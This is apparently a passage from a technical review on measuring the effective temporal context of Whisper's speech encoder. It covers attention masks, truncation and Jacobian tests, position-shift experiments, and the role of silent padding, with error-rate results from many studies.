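Jia and colleagues measured how large such a mismatch can be. With full attention, their encoder had an error rate of 5.5% on 95 recordings of people reading audiobooks. When they blocked attention to future chunks but not past ones, the rate rose to 23.8%. Fine-tuning the model with chunked masks lowered the rate to 9.0%, which removed about four fifths of the increase even though the frames still had no access to future chunks. Their encoder also contains convolutions, and they trained it on far less data than Whisper, so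 the proportion may be different for Whisper.

The mask also affects the silence after speech. Without a mask, the frames after the end of speech attend back to it. Suppose the speech ends at frame 500. At *k* = 75, no information from the speech can get past frame 800, so the last 700 of the 1,500 frames depend only on silence and position. At *k* = 10, this is true of about 960 frames. The decoder can attend to all of these frames, but it was not trained on padding in this state. This could cause some of the errors, even if the frames during speech lost nothing important.

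Reid also tested only one clip and one model, with no error rate over a larger set of recordings. Truncating the audio tests more directly whether a frame depends on distant sound, because it leaves attention unmasked.

### Blocks with a fixed limit

A block-diagonal mask gives a limit that does not grow with depth. It divides the clip into blocks of *B* frames and allows attention only within a block:

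*M*(*i*, *j*) = 0 if ⌊*i*/*B*⌋ = ⌊*j*/*B*⌋, and −∞ otherwise.

The brackets mean rounding down, so with *B* = 250 the first block is frames 0 to 249, the first five seconds. No frame in this block can attend to frame 250 in any layer, and attention cannot pass information between them through other frames. Only the convolutions before the first layer carry information across the boundary, and they reach only a few hundredths of a second past it.

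The available context varies within a block. A frame in the middle of a five-second block has 2.5 seconds of context on each side, while the first frame has almost five seconds after it and none before it.

*WhisperKit* (Durmus, Okan and colleagues, 2025) used such masks to make Whisper Large v3 Turbo fast enough for live transcription on Apple devices. Turbo has the same encoder as large-v3 but 4 decoder layers instead of 32, according to *Where Words Begin and End* (2026). With full attention, updating the text every second for one minute takes 60 runs of the encoder, each on a full 30-second input, for a total of 30 minutes of processed audio. With isolated blocks, the software can compute a block of silence once and reuse it.

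Durmus and colleagues, unlike Reid, retrained the encoder for each mask. They used self-distillation, in which a modified copy of a model learns to reproduce the original's output. The training recordings came from Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. They then measured WER on LibriSpeech test-clean, a set of clear audiobook recordings, and earnings22, a set of company earnings calls in many accents.

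| What a frame can attend to | WER on LibriSpeech test-clean | WER on earnings22 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole clip (original model) | 1.93% | 11.55% |
| Its own 15-second block | 2.25% | 12.85% |
| Its own 10-second block | 3.39% | 13.86% |
| Its own 5-second block | 25.58% | 39.75% |
| Its own 5-second block and all earlier ones | 2.32% | 12.89% |

The 15-second blocks reduce accuracy only slightly and cut the encoder's running time by about 65%. Isolated five-second blocks raise the number of word errors on test-clean, which contains about 52,600 words, from roughly 1,000 in the original model to about 13,500. Giving each five-second block access to the earlier ones, an arrangement called a block-causal mask, brings the number back down to about 1,200.

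The small effect of 15-second blocks on test-clean is weak evidence that the restriction does little harm. The set's 2,620 recordings average 20 words, which take seven or eight seconds to read. Most of them fit inside one 15-second block, so the mask separates speech only from padding. Earnings22 is a better test because earnings calls are long enough to fill the whole 30-second input with speech. On earnings22, splitting each input into halves raised WER by 1.3 percentage points, and splitting it into thirds raised it by 2.3.

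### Why accuracy collapses at five seconds

The block-causal result suggests that missing future context does not cause the collapse. With block-causal attention, the first block has exactly the same context as an isolated first block, and no later block can use audio from after its own end. Accuracy barely drops, so the encoder can work without audio from beyond the current five-second block. If the collapse happens because five seconds of context is too little, the missing context must be from the past.

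Some future context does matter at shorter range. Durmus and colleagues also tried a mask that let each frame attend only to earlier frames, and found it too strict. *Adapting Whisper for Streaming Speech Recognition via Two-Pass Decoding* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2025) retrained Whisper medium so that each frame could use the past and the rest of its own short chunk. On earnings calls, WER fell from 25.54% with 100 ms chunks to 17.30% with one-second chunks, but only to 16.65% with 1.5-second chunks. With short chunks, the model made more formatting errors, such as writing "1.3 million dollars" instead of "$1.3 million", because the word "dollars" had not arrived yet.

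Another possible cause is that block boundaries split some words. In isolated blocks, no frame can attend to both parts of a split word. With a block-causal mask, frames after the boundary can still attend to the beginning of the word, which would help explain the recovery.

By a rough count, split words could explain the whole rise in errors with 15- and 10-second blocks, but they cannot explain the collapse with 5-second blocks unless each boundary also disturbs the words around it. At 150 words a minute, a 30-second input from an earnings call contains 75 words. Blocks of 15, 10 and 5 seconds put one, two and five boundaries inside each input. The rise in errors is therefore about 1.0 extra wrong word per boundary with 15-second blocks, 0.9 with 10-second blocks and 4.2 with 5-second blocks.

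In the system Jia and colleagues built, the decoder repeated words and phrases at chunk boundaries when context was short, but never with full attention. The WhisperKit results do not separate repeated, missing and wrong words, so they do not show whether the same thing happened there.

The evidence is strongest for limited retraining. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) also started from the Whisper large-v3 encoder and restricted its attention to isolated two-second blocks. The complete system reached a WER of 1.8% on test-clean, the same as the report gives for Whisper large-v3, so transcription can remain accurate with short blocks.

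This comparison is confounded because Qwen2.5-Omni had far more training than the WhisperKit encoders, including 300 billion tokens of audio data in one stage, and uses a large language model to write its text. That language model may be better than Whisper's small decoder at joining the blocks. Still, the amount of retraining has a clear effect when the design stays the same. When Zhou and colleagues increased their training data from 725 to 5,800 hours, WER fell from 21.09% to 17.30%.

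Common Voice may also have been poor training data for five-second blocks. Its recordings typically last around five seconds, so few would have had much speech on both sides of a block boundary. But the 10- and 15-second versions were trained on even fewer such recordings and did well, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Research on language models suggests another possible explanation for Whisper's collapse. Many language models put a lot of attention on the first few tokens regardless of their meaning, apparently as a place to put weight that isn't needed elsewhere. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) explains that performance collapses when a sliding window excludes those tokens and recovers when they are restored. In WhisperKit, the block-causal mask lets every block attend to the start of the clip, while isolated blocks cut it off for everything after the first block.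 But isolated 10- and 15-second blocks cause little damage, so losing the opening frames does not by itself explain the collapse, even if Whisper uses them in this way.

The most likely explanation combines two of these causes. The original encoder makes some use of earlier audio, and a short round of retraining could not make up for losing it when the blocks became very short. The block-causal design needs less adjustment because it keeps earlier audio available. *GLM-4-Voice* (2024) also supports this design. Its developers fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 with block-causal attention and reached a WER of 2.10% on clean LibriSpeech recordings, even though they also compressed the encoder's output to 12.5 frames a second.

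All these results are indirect evidence about the original Whisper, because a retrained encoder can learn to do without context that the original used. A low error rate shows only that the task can be done with limited attention. The same applies to encoders built with windows from the start. *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) describes a 32-layer encoder whose frames attend only to the previous 15 seconds in each layer. The full system roughly matches Whisper's accuracy with a delay of 480 ms. Each layer extends the encoder's reach by another 15 seconds, so information could in principle travel back eight minutes.

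### Windowed attention in BrainWhisperer

Reid's findings influenced the design of *BrainWhisperer*, in which Boccato, Olak and Ferrante (2026) adapted Whisper to decode attempted speech from electrodes in the brains of people with paralysis. The input is a record of neural activity, sampled 50 times a second, instead of a spectrogram. They cite Reid's post for the idea that early encoder layers respond to speech sounds and attend locally, and they give those layers the same kind of windowed mask that Reid used.

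They expected a window to help the early layers concentrate on the relevant brain activity, because the signals that control the lips and tongue at a given moment should depend mostly on the sounds just before and after it. The best version of the system had a word error rate of 8.7% on a public benchmark when it produced text directly.

Boccato and colleagues trained the modified model on brain signals, so their result does not test locality in Whisper, and a window that helps there need not suit audio. They report that removing the windows made the system worse, but they don't give the size of the effect or the width of the window. They also describe the design inconsistently. In the main text, the windows are in the first three of six encoder layers. In the appendix, they are in every layer up to the one that predicts speech sounds, which is the fifth according to the main text. In both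 versions at least one later layer has full attention, so the frames that reach the decoder can still carry information from the entire recording.

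## Cutting away the surrounding audio to measure effective context

A mask changes how the encoder works, so a poor transcript may come from the mismatch with training rather than from missing sound. Another approach is to leave the encoder unchanged and run it twice, once on the full recording and once with the audio far from a given frame removed, then compare that frame's vectors from the two runs.

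Meng and colleagues developed this test, along with a related one that uses the network's derivatives without removing any audio. Both tests work on any layer and need no transcripts. Meng and colleagues did not test Whisper, and no later study seems to have measured its effective context directly, so the available evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

### Truncation

The truncation test keeps *W* frames on each side of frame *t*, discards the rest of the input, and runs the network again:

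*D*(*W*) = average over *t* of *d*( *h*(*t*), *h*′(*t*, *W*) ).

Here *h*(*t*) is the vector for frame *t* computed from the full input *x*(1), …, *x*(*T*), and *h*′(*t*, *W*) is the vector for the same frame computed from only *x*(*t* − *W*), …, *x*(*t* + *W*). The function *d* can be the Euclidean distance between the two vectors, or the change in error rate of a simple classifier applied to the vectors, for example to identify the phone being spoken.

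Take a toy encoder with one number per frame. Its output for each frame is 60% of that frame's input, 15% of each neighbour's and 5% of the input two positions away on either side. If the input is 4, 2, 6, 8, 10, the output for the third frame is

0.60 × 6 + 0.15 × (2 + 8) + 0.05 × (4 + 10) = 5.8.

With *W* = 1, the outermost frames drop out and the output falls to 5.1, a distance of 0.7. With *W* = 0, it falls to 3.6, a distance of 2.2. The effective context is therefore one frame on either side if we tolerate a distance of 1, but two frames if we tolerate only 0.5.

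The classifier version is usually less sensitive, because a vector can change somewhat before the classifier predicts a different phone. Both versions keep equal amounts of past and future audio, which assumes the two matter about equally.

### The Jacobian

The second test asks how much the vector for frame *t* would change if the input at time *τ* changed very slightly. An input frame contains *K* numbers and an output vector contains *D*, so there are *K* × *D* derivatives, and the table that holds them is called the Jacobian. The influence of input frame *τ* on output frame *t* is the overall size of that table:

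*s*(*t*, *τ*) = √( Σ ( ∂*h*(*t*, *m*) / ∂*x*(*τ*, *n*) )² ), summed over output numbers *m* and input numbers *n*.

If one input number affects two output numbers with slopes of 0.3 and 0.4, for instance, the influence is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

Meng and colleagues then add up the influence at each time shift *σ* over all frames and recordings:

*S*(*σ*) = Σ *s*(*t*, *t* + *σ*).

They rescale the result so that it sums to one over a fixed window. *S*(0) is then the share of influence that comes from the frame's own input. They call the rest, 1 − *S*(0), the contextualization score. It is zero if a frame depends only on its own input and approaches one if its own input hardly matters.

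In the toy encoder, the derivatives are the weights. The influences on the third frame are 0.05, 0.15, 0.60, 0.15 and 0.05, and every other frame away from the edges has the same pattern. *S*(0) is therefore 0.60 and the contextualization is 0.40. This score does not measure distance, because an encoder that took the same 40% from a frame five seconds away would also score 0.40. Measuring how far the context reaches requires the whole curve *S*(*σ*).

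The two tests agree on the toy encoder because its output is a weighted sum. Suppose we add a switch that raises the output by 2 whenever the input ten frames earlier is above 5. If that input is 8, a tiny change doesn't flip the switch, so the derivative is zero and the Jacobian test shows no influence. But truncation removes the 8, so the output drops by 2. Real networks are smoother, but parts of them can saturate in a similar way.

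Truncation has the opposite weakness to the Jacobian test, which leaves the recording unchanged. A truncated recording may be unlike anything in the network's training data, and that may cause some of the change in the vector.

### HuBERT and the supervised models

Meng and colleagues ran the truncation test on all 12 layers of HuBERT base, using recordings of people reading the Wall Street Journal. The recordings averaged 7.8 seconds. Once the window reached 2 seconds in total, or one second on either side, phone error rates were close to those with the full recording. The vectors themselves stabilized only when the window reached 4 seconds. The researchers conclude that HuBERT's effective context is about 2 seconds on either side.

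For the Jacobian test, they first trained three small models with the same six-layer design on the same recordings. For each 20 ms frame, one model predicted the pitch, one the phone and one the word, so differences in how much context the models used should come from the task. The pitch model used the least context and the word model the most. In all three, influence peaked sharply at the frame itself and fell off at a similar rate into the past and the future, which supports the symmetric window in the truncation test.

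HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM all became more contextualized from layer 1 to about layer 7, then levelled off at a lower score than the phone model's. Classifiers tended to have lower error rates when predicting phones or words from layers with higher scores. For words, the error rate stayed high in the first few layers and started to fall only once contextualization had reached a certain level. An untrained network also became more contextualized with depth, so part of the score comes from the network's design rather than its training.

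The influence curves look much narrower than 2 seconds, but many small influences can add up. Meng and colleagues computed the curves over 5 seconds on each side, which is about 500 frames besides the central one, but plotted only 0.7 seconds on each side because most of the influence comes from the centre. If the central frame had 60% of the influence and the others shared the rest equally, each would have 0.08%. That is negligible beside the peak, but removing all 500 frames could change the vector a lot.

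The researchers also used HuBERT's ninth layer to identify phones as speech arrives, without retraining the model or the classifier:

| Past audio | Future audio | Phone error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 11.9% |
| All | 400 ms | 12.5% |
| 2 s | 400 ms | 13.7% |

Limiting the future context to 400 ms raises the error rate by 0.6 percentage points. Meng and colleagues say in their introduction that also limiting the past context to 2 seconds brings the total increase to 1.5 points, but the error rates they report later imply 1.8. This small discrepancy doesn't affect their argument that HuBERT can run with limited context.

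The last row does show that HuBERT uses some audio from more than 2 seconds back, since cutting the past to 2 seconds raises the error rate by 1.2 points, or about a tenth. Perhaps older audio partly makes up for the missing future audio, which would explain why the loss did not appear when the window extended equally in both directions.

It's hard to say which of these models is the best guide to Whisper. OpenAI trained Whisper to write words, which suggests a longer context like the word model's. But each frame of the word model has to identify a word by itself, whereas Whisper's decoder can combine many frames, so some of that work may happen in the decoder instead of the encoder.

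### The same sound in different surroundings

An older method, from *Understanding Adaptive, Multiscale Temporal Integration In Deep Speech Recognition Systems* (Keshishian, Norman-Haignere and Mesgarani, 2021), uses neither gradients nor removed audio. It places the same piece of speech in two different contexts and checks whether a unit in the network responds the same way in both. The paper avoids gradients because a gradient at one point in a nonlinear system may not reflect how the system behaves overall.

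They cut 6,184 segments of equal length from recorded speech, join them in random order, and then join them again in a different random order. Each segment now appears twice, with different neighbours each time. At every moment within the segments, they correlate the unit's responses across the two orders:

*ρ*(*t*) = correlation over segments *s* of *r*_A(*s*, *t*) and *r*_B(*s*, *t*),

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the responses in the two orders. If the unit depends only on audio inside the segment, the responses match and the correlation is one. If it depends mostly on the neighbours, the correlation is near zero. The researchers repeat this for 23 segment lengths from 20 ms to 2.48 seconds. They define the integration window as the length at which the highest correlation reaches 0.75.

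Suppose a unit responds to four segments with 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one order and with 2, 1, 4 and 3 in the other. The correlation between the two sets is 0.6. With slightly longer segments, the second set becomes 1, 2, 4 and 3, and the correlation rises to 0.8. If the segments were 200 ms long in the first case and 240 ms in the second, a straight line between the two points crosses 0.75 at 230 ms.

Keshishian and colleagues applied the method to DeepSpeech2, a speech recognition model with two convolutional layers followed by five recurrent layers, which pass information from one time step to the next and don't use attention. The median window grew from 58 ms in the first layer to 592 ms in the last recurrent layer. In an untrained copy, all five recurrent layers had medians between 167 and 204 ms. Training shortened the windows in the early layers and lengthened them in the later ones.

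These figures don't show that HuBERT, at 4 seconds in total, uses seven times as much context, because the criteria differ. Outside audio can still affect the response at a correlation of 0.75, whereas Meng and colleagues waited until the vectors had nearly stopped changing.

Keshishian and colleagues also slowed the speech down and sped it up by 20% to see whether the windows changed in duration with it. Their adaptation index divides the relative change in the window by the relative change in the speech. For example, if speech becomes 20% longer and the window grows from 500 to 584 ms, or by 16.8%, the index is 0.84. For slowed speech, the median index was 0.19 in the first recurrent layer and 0.84 in the third. Early layers had windows of nearly fixed duration, while later layers covered roughly the same stretch of speech at different speeds. If Whisper behaves similarly, its effective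 context in seconds will depend on how fast people talk, and a measurement from slow audiobooks won't apply to fast conversation.

The researchers suggested applying the method to attention-based models next. It suits Whisper because every clip can be filled with real speech. But Whisper adds a different position embedding to each frame, so the segment should start at the same time in both clips.

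### Whisper with past audio only

The closest work to a truncation experiment on Whisper comes from research on voice assistants, which have to detect when a person has finished speaking. In *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders*, Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke (2026) trained a small classifier to detect turn ends from individual frames at layer 6 of Whisper small's 12-layer encoder, without retraining the encoder. They used telephone conversations in English, Spanish, German, Mandarin and Japanese.

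The researchers computed the frames in two ways. In a full pass, the encoder received the whole example at once, so every frame could draw on later audio. In a causal pass, it received the audio in steps of 160 ms, and each frame could draw only on what had arrived by the end of its step. They recomputed the spectrogram at each step from the audio so far, because Whisper's loudness scaling would otherwise have carried information about later audio into earlier frames. The convolutions still let in about 10 ms of later audio.

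They scored the classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a frame within 200 ms of a turn end above a frame from the middle of a turn. Guessing gives 0.5. The causal pass averaged 0.888 when the classifier was trained and tested on the same language, and the full pass scored about 0.07 higher. The classifier therefore misranked about 11% of pairs with past audio only and about 4% with the full example.

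The simplest reading is that frames in the sixth layer contain useful information about what comes next. That would be some evidence against strict locality, but it wouldn't show how far the context extends. Each example ran for up to 1.3 seconds past the end of the turn, so in the full pass a frame just before the end could include information from the pause that followed. The researchers call silence a weak cue, because people also pause in the middle of a turn, but it could still help distinguish the end of a turn from continuous speech. A frame 100 ms before the end would need only slightly more than 100 ms of later context to include some of that silence. The examples were also short, averaging 2.9 seconds (74,646 examples in 59.5 hours), so the comparison could hardly detect a dependence on audio ten seconds away.

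The causal pass may also do worse for a reason other than missing information. If silence fills the rest of Whisper's 30-second input, as it does in the standard software, the encoder receives speech that stops abruptly at the end of every step. This is a particular problem for a classifier that detects the ends of turns, because every step then resembles the end of a turn.

Sharon and colleagues found a much larger effect in XLS-R, a multilingual model related to wav2vec 2.0. On English, Spanish and Mandarin, its causal AUC was 0.670 from the final layer but 0.861 from layer 18 of 24, so dependence on later audio can vary a lot between layers of one model. Whisper's sixth layer scored 0.878 on the same languages. The researchers compared Whisper's layers using only the full pass, so there could be a similar drop in its final layer, which the decoder reads.

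### Predicting brain activity with longer and shorter clips

Neuroscientists have varied the length of Whisper's input more widely than anyone else. In these studies, researchers record people's brain activity while they listen to a story. The researchers then run the same audio through Whisper, fit a regression that predicts the recordings from the encoder's vectors, and test it on held-out parts of the story. The score is the correlation *r* between predicted and recorded activity.

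*Deep-learning models reveal how context and listener attention shape electrophysiological correlates* (Anderson, Davis and Lalor, 2024) used scalp recordings (EEG) from 19 people who listened to about an hour of *The Old Man and the Sea*. The study limited the preceding audio given to Whisper base to 0.5, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, and used vectors from the last encoder layer to predict the EEG. Ten seconds of audio predicted the EEG best, with an average *r* of 0.056, compared with 0.051 for half a second.

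That is an increase from about 0.26% to 0.31% of the variance in the EEG, which the researchers call modest, though it was statistically significant. They compressed each vector to 10 numbers before fitting the regression, which could have discarded much of the difference that context makes. They also point out that a longer clip might help by giving Whisper more of the speaker's voice, pitch or accent to adjust to, rather than more words.

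*Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. It tested seven audio window lengths from 0.5 to 30 seconds, using only the last frame of each window to predict brain activity. The first version of Whisper large and the largest HuBERT model predicted best with 30 seconds, while WavLM did best with 5 seconds.

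The HuBERT result shows why these scores can't measure effective context. Meng and colleagues found that HuBERT's vectors barely depend on audio more than 2 seconds away, yet here a 30-second window beat a 5-second one. One study used a 12-layer model and the other a 48-layer model, so the larger one may use more context. Or the small amount of information from far away may be useful for predicting brain activity. Context could also change a vector greatly in ways that have nothing to do with the brain. Shimizu and colleagues warn that the best window length may reflect quirks of the model rather than the brain, and they cite the result from Anderson and colleagues as an example.

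Another result from Shimizu and colleagues suggests that short clips are themselves a problem for Whisper. They built a description of word meanings that covered at most 4.75 seconds of speech, and checked how much of its contribution to predicting brain activity Whisper's vectors could also supply. For HuBERT and WavLM, this share stopped growing at a window of 5 seconds, as one would expect. For Whisper, it kept growing up to 30 seconds. They suggest this may be because Whisper's training clips were all 30 seconds long. Longer clips might also help Whisper identify the words in the last few seconds, so this pattern alone is not evidence that its frames store meaning from 30 seconds back.

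The regression can also add context. In *Mind the Gap*, Han, Cho and colleagues (2025) predicted brain scans from Whisper vectors computed over 16-second windows. The regression used vectors from 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds before each scan to allow for the slow response of blood flow. Together these vectors covered audio from as far back as 24 seconds before the scan, although each covered only 16 seconds.

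Shimizu and colleagues tested the frames more directly by trying to reconstruct the last half second of the spectrogram from a window's final frame. In early layers of Whisper's encoder, the reconstruction was accurate for a short stretch of sound. In later layers it was blurrier but reached further back, which is consistent with context widening with depth. However, this test can't measure context beyond half a second, and the reconstruction may work partly because neighbouring speech sounds are easy to predict from one another.

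### Running the test on Whisper

A direct measurement would start with clips in which speech fills all 30 seconds, and with a target frame near the middle. One keeps *W* encoder frames on either side, replaces the rest of the audio, and compares the target's vector with the original at every layer. Because each frame covers 65 ms and the frames are 20 ms apart, the audio to keep is

65 + 40*W* milliseconds.

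For *W* = 50, this is 2,065 ms. A raw distance between vectors is hard to interpret, so it helps to divide it by the typical distance between two unrelated frames in the same layer. If the target moves by 3 and unrelated frames are typically 12 apart, the result is 0.25.

The main difficulty is deciding what to put in place of the missing audio. Cropping is common in practice. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026) describes feeding short segments to Whisper base and keeping only the frames that match their length, such as the first 110 for a 2.2-second segment. *Scaling Audio Models Efficiently* (2026) shortens the encoder's input, so that 15 seconds of audio gives 750 positions instead of 1,500. Either way, the target frame moves to a new position, and the amount of padding or the length of the input changes. *Voxtral*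 (2025), which presents a model built on the Whisper large-v3 encoder, reports that performance declined without Whisper's padding to 30 seconds, even after the encoder was tuned to adapt.

Replacing the surrounding audio with silence or noise keeps the target in place but has its own side effects. Each replacement therefore needs a control that reproduces these effects without removing the context, or at least shows how large they are.

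| Replacement for the surrounding audio | What changes besides the context | Control |
|---|---|---|
| None (cropped input) | Position of the target frame; padding or input length | Shift the uncut recording by the same amount |
| Silence | Long gaps and abrupt starts and stops | Silence a stretch of fixed length at different distances |
| Noise | The clip seems to come from a noisy place | Compare several samples of noise with one another |
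| Other speech | Words and possibly the speaker | Use several replacements, some in the same voice |

Suppose cropping to one second on either side moves the target by 0.30, and shifting the uncut recording moves it by 0.25. These distances can't simply be subtracted, but most of the movement probably comes from the new position. Without the shifted recording as a control, one would have attributed the movement to the missing speech. If one replaces the surrounding audio with silence, noise or other speech, the loudness scaling should also stay as it was in the original clip, since the replaced part may contain the loudest sound.

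A small distance is more informative than a large one. If the target frame's representation barely changes with any of the replacements, the frame doesn't depend much on the surrounding audio, because an artefact would normally increase the distance. A large distance could come from lost context or from the replacement itself. Other speech is probably the best replacement for the main test because it most closely resembles Whisper's training data. Cutting only the past or only the future would show whether the two matter equally.

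The Jacobian test would be a useful check because it doesn't change position, padding or loudness. It should start from the frames after the convolutions, as Meng and colleagues did for HuBERT. If it started from the spectrogram, even a perfectly local frame would depend on five mel frames and look contextualized. The test needs one backward pass for each number in a frame's vector. For Whisper tiny that is 384 passes per frame, or 576,000 for all 1,500 frames of a clip, so one would sample a few dozen frames. Running the test on an untrained copy of the encoder would show how much of the spread comes from the architecture.

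For Whisper tiny, the windows should range from a fraction of a second to more than six seconds on either side. Six seconds is the furthest that information could travel when Reid limited attention to 75 frames and still got a partly readable transcript. If the vectors stop changing once the window reaches one second, Reid's claim of localized storage would have much stronger support than the masked transcripts could provide. If they are still changing at six seconds, the transcript survived because the decoder could still use altered frames.

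## Shifting the audio, padding and clip-wide loudness

Cropping or replacing the audio around a frame can also change the frame's position number, the amount of silence in the input, and the loudness limit that Whisper applies to the whole clip. Each of these can alter a frame even if the sound near it stays the same. In a truncation test, that change would look like dependence on distant speech.

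### The shift test

To find out how much a frame depends on its position, one can delay the audio and look at the same sound in its new place. One adds *s* × 20 ms of silence at the start of a recording and removes the same amount from the padding at the end. The sound that was behind frame *t* is now behind frame *t* + *s*, so the test compares those two vectors:

*D*(*s*) = average over *t* of *d*( *h*(*t*), *h*′(*t* + *s*) ).

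Here *h* comes from the original clip, *h*′ from the delayed one, and *d* is the distance between two vectors. If position made no difference, *D*(*s*) would be zero for every delay.

The delay has to be a multiple of 20 ms, which is two mel frames. The second convolution has a stride of two mel frames, so each 20 ms of delay shifts the convolution output by exactly one encoder frame. If "hello" occupies encoder frames 50 to 70, a delay of one second puts the same convolution outputs in frames 100 to 120.

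A 10 ms delay shifts the audio by half an encoder frame, so no encoder frame after the delay covers exactly the same audio as one before it. Encoder frame 100, for example, normally covers mel frames 198 to 202. After the delay, it covers what were mel frames 197 to 201, and frame 101 covers what were 199 to 203. The vectors therefore differ even before the first attention layer. Such a delay tests how sensitive the frames are to fine timing rather than position.

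Even if a sound is delayed by exactly 20 ms, we can't expect the encoder's output vectors to match the original ones, because the encoder adds different position vectors to the delayed sound. If *c*(*t*) is the output of the convolutions and *p*(*t*) the position vector, the first layer receives *c*(*t*) + *p*(*t*) in the original clip and *c*(*t*) + *p*(*t* + *s*) in the delayed one, where *s* is the delay in encoder positions. *Exploring Length Generalization For Transformer-based Speech Enhancement* (2025) calls this scheme absolute position encoding.

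The size of this change depends only on the delay:

|*p*(*t* + *s*) − *p*(*t*)| = |*p*| × √(2 − 2*ρ*(*s*)),

where *ρ*(*s*) is the dot product of the two position vectors as a share of its maximum. In Whisper tiny, a delay of one frame changes the position vector by about a quarter of its length. Half a second changes it by about 90%, and five seconds by 115%. Most of the effect on the input is therefore present at half a second, and longer delays add little.

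An attention head can treat the same pair of sounds differently at different points in the clip. The dot product of two position vectors depends only on how far apart the frames are, but the model multiplies the vectors by learned query and key matrices before taking the dot product. Suppose the position vector for frame *i* has just two numbers, sin(30° × *i*) and cos(30° × *i*), and a head uses only the first. For frames 1 and 2, the product is 0.50 × 0.87 = 0.43. For frames 3 and 4, it is 1.00 × 0.87 = 0.87. The full dot product is 0.87 both times. Zhang and colleagues removed the position pattern from their speech codec partly because attention can vary with position in this way.

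Delaying a padded recording by a multiple of 20 ms also changes only position. The convolutions produce the same speech and silence vectors in a different order, apart from a few at the edges of the clip. Attention ignores order except through the position embeddings. If every frame kept its old position embedding after the delay, the encoder would produce the original outputs in a different order. So apart from these edge effects, any distance above zero comes from the position embeddings.

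### Published tests with shifted audio

There seem to be no published measurements of *D*(*s*) for Whisper's encoder. The closest result concerns how predicted timestamps respond to very short delays. *Where Words Begin and End* describes a Whisper-based model that marks where each word starts and stops, and tests it on recordings from TIMIT, a collection of read sentences. The test shifts each clip by part of a 20 ms frame and tracks 22,050 predicted boundaries. The boundaries moved by the same amount as the audio, whereas each would have moved by either 0 or 20 ms if the model had identified only the frame it fell in.

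The frames must therefore contain timing information finer than their spacing. This fits with the overlap between frames, since a sound that moves by 10 ms slightly changes several neighbouring vectors. The result doesn't show how far the vectors moved, or whether they would stay the same after a shift of a whole frame.

Similar tests exist for audio codecs, which turn sound into a sequence of codes and back. *AudioCodecBench* (2025) delays the audio by 2 ms and checks whether the codes change. Codecs built to capture the content of speech kept more of their codes than those built to reproduce the exact sound. Whisper was trained to transcribe speech, so its later layers might also be fairly stable under small delays, but no one seems to have tested this.

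For transcripts, the closest experiment to a shift test is in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), which adds silence or other sounds before, after, or on both sides of 80 recordings that Whisper transcribes correctly. Silence at the start delays the speech, as in the shift test. But transcripts don't show how much the encoder's frames changed, since the text can stay the same when every frame changes, and the decoder can produce different text even when the frames barely change.

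### Removing the silence after short recordings

Whisper's encoder can run on less than 30 seconds of input, since neither convolution nor attention needs a fixed length. Skipping the silent padding would save a lot of computation, so several groups have tried it.

*Moonshine* (Jeffries, King and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper tiny.en, the English-only version of tiny, on LibriSpeech test-clean, leaving out nine recordings longer than 30 seconds. Without padding there are fewer frames than position vectors, so the researchers tried taking vectors from the start of the list and from the end.

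| Input | Positions of a 10-second recording | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Padded to 30 seconds | 0–499, then silence | 5.21% |
| No padding, first position vectors | 0–499 | 107.38% |
| No padding, last position vectors | 1,000–1,499 | 18.45% |

The error rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors, and many of these transcripts ended in repetition. In the second row, the speech has the same position vectors as in the first, so the collapse is caused only by removing the silence. The last two rows differ only in position, yet the error rate falls from 107% to 18%.

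This is the best available evidence that absolute position matters to Whisper's transcripts, although both unpadded inputs are unlike its training data. A possible explanation is that training inputs always ended at position 1,499, so speech that stopped at position 499 always had silence after it. With the last position vectors, the recording ends where a full training clip would. In a normally padded clip, a delay probably does much less harm, because Whisper's training data contained words throughout the 30 seconds.

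*WhisperFlow* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2025) reports a smaller loss of accuracy on LibriSpeech. The error rate was 4.8% with full padding, 9.7% with none, 11.1% with one second of silence and 8.3% with five seconds. The gap between 9.7% and 107% for unpadded audio may come from model size or decoding software. Wang and colleagues did not use the tiny model in their main tests, and a decoder stuck in a loop can add any number of errors.

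One of their examples is a recording that ends with the words "who uttered them". Without padding, Whisper transcribed these words correctly but then kept going, adding "A new adventure". With five seconds of silence, it added "The poor wretch! The poor" instead.

### Whether padding supplies context

Silent padding marks where the speech ends, provides frames that attention can use, and brings the input to the length Whisper was trained on. Any of these effects could explain why padding helps.

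Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *NPUsper*, argue that padding mainly stops the model from adding text that isn't in the audio. They were building a live transcription system for phones, where padding takes up much of the computing time. Whisper base added text in 34.4% of 250 LibriSpeech recordings without padding and in none with it. Without padding, the larger models also added text, small in 24.0% of recordings and medium in 36.4%.

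Lee and colleagues then deleted the words that Whisper generated beyond the end of the correct transcript. The remaining text was nearly as accurate without padding as with it. If the speech frames had lost important information, Whisper should also have made more errors within the sentences.

On recorded TED talks, however, the complete system had a word error rate of 14.2% with unpadded inputs of a few seconds, against 11.3% and 11.4% for two systems that use 30-second windows. Those windows also contain earlier speech, and the systems decode differently, so the gap of about three points doesn't measure what padding contributes.

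*Voxtral* offers a cleaner comparison by training its Whisper-based encoder once with padding and once without. Without padding, English transcription was almost as good, French was worse by 0.5 percentage points, and accuracy on spoken questions was about the same. The final model keeps the padding to get the best transcription scores. A model trained without padding evidently loses little without it, so most of the damage in the other experiments comes from a mismatch with training.

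Silence can still help a model for reasons other than its length. In *Voxtral Realtime*, whose encoder attends only backward, adding 32 frames of silence before the audio lowered the error rate from 10.98% to 7.73% on long English recordings and from 9.10% to 8.47% on short ones. Its developers suggest that the silent frames attract spare attention, as the first tokens do in language models, but they did not test this. The same explanation may not apply to Whisper, where the silence comes after the speech and the silent frames attend back to the speech.

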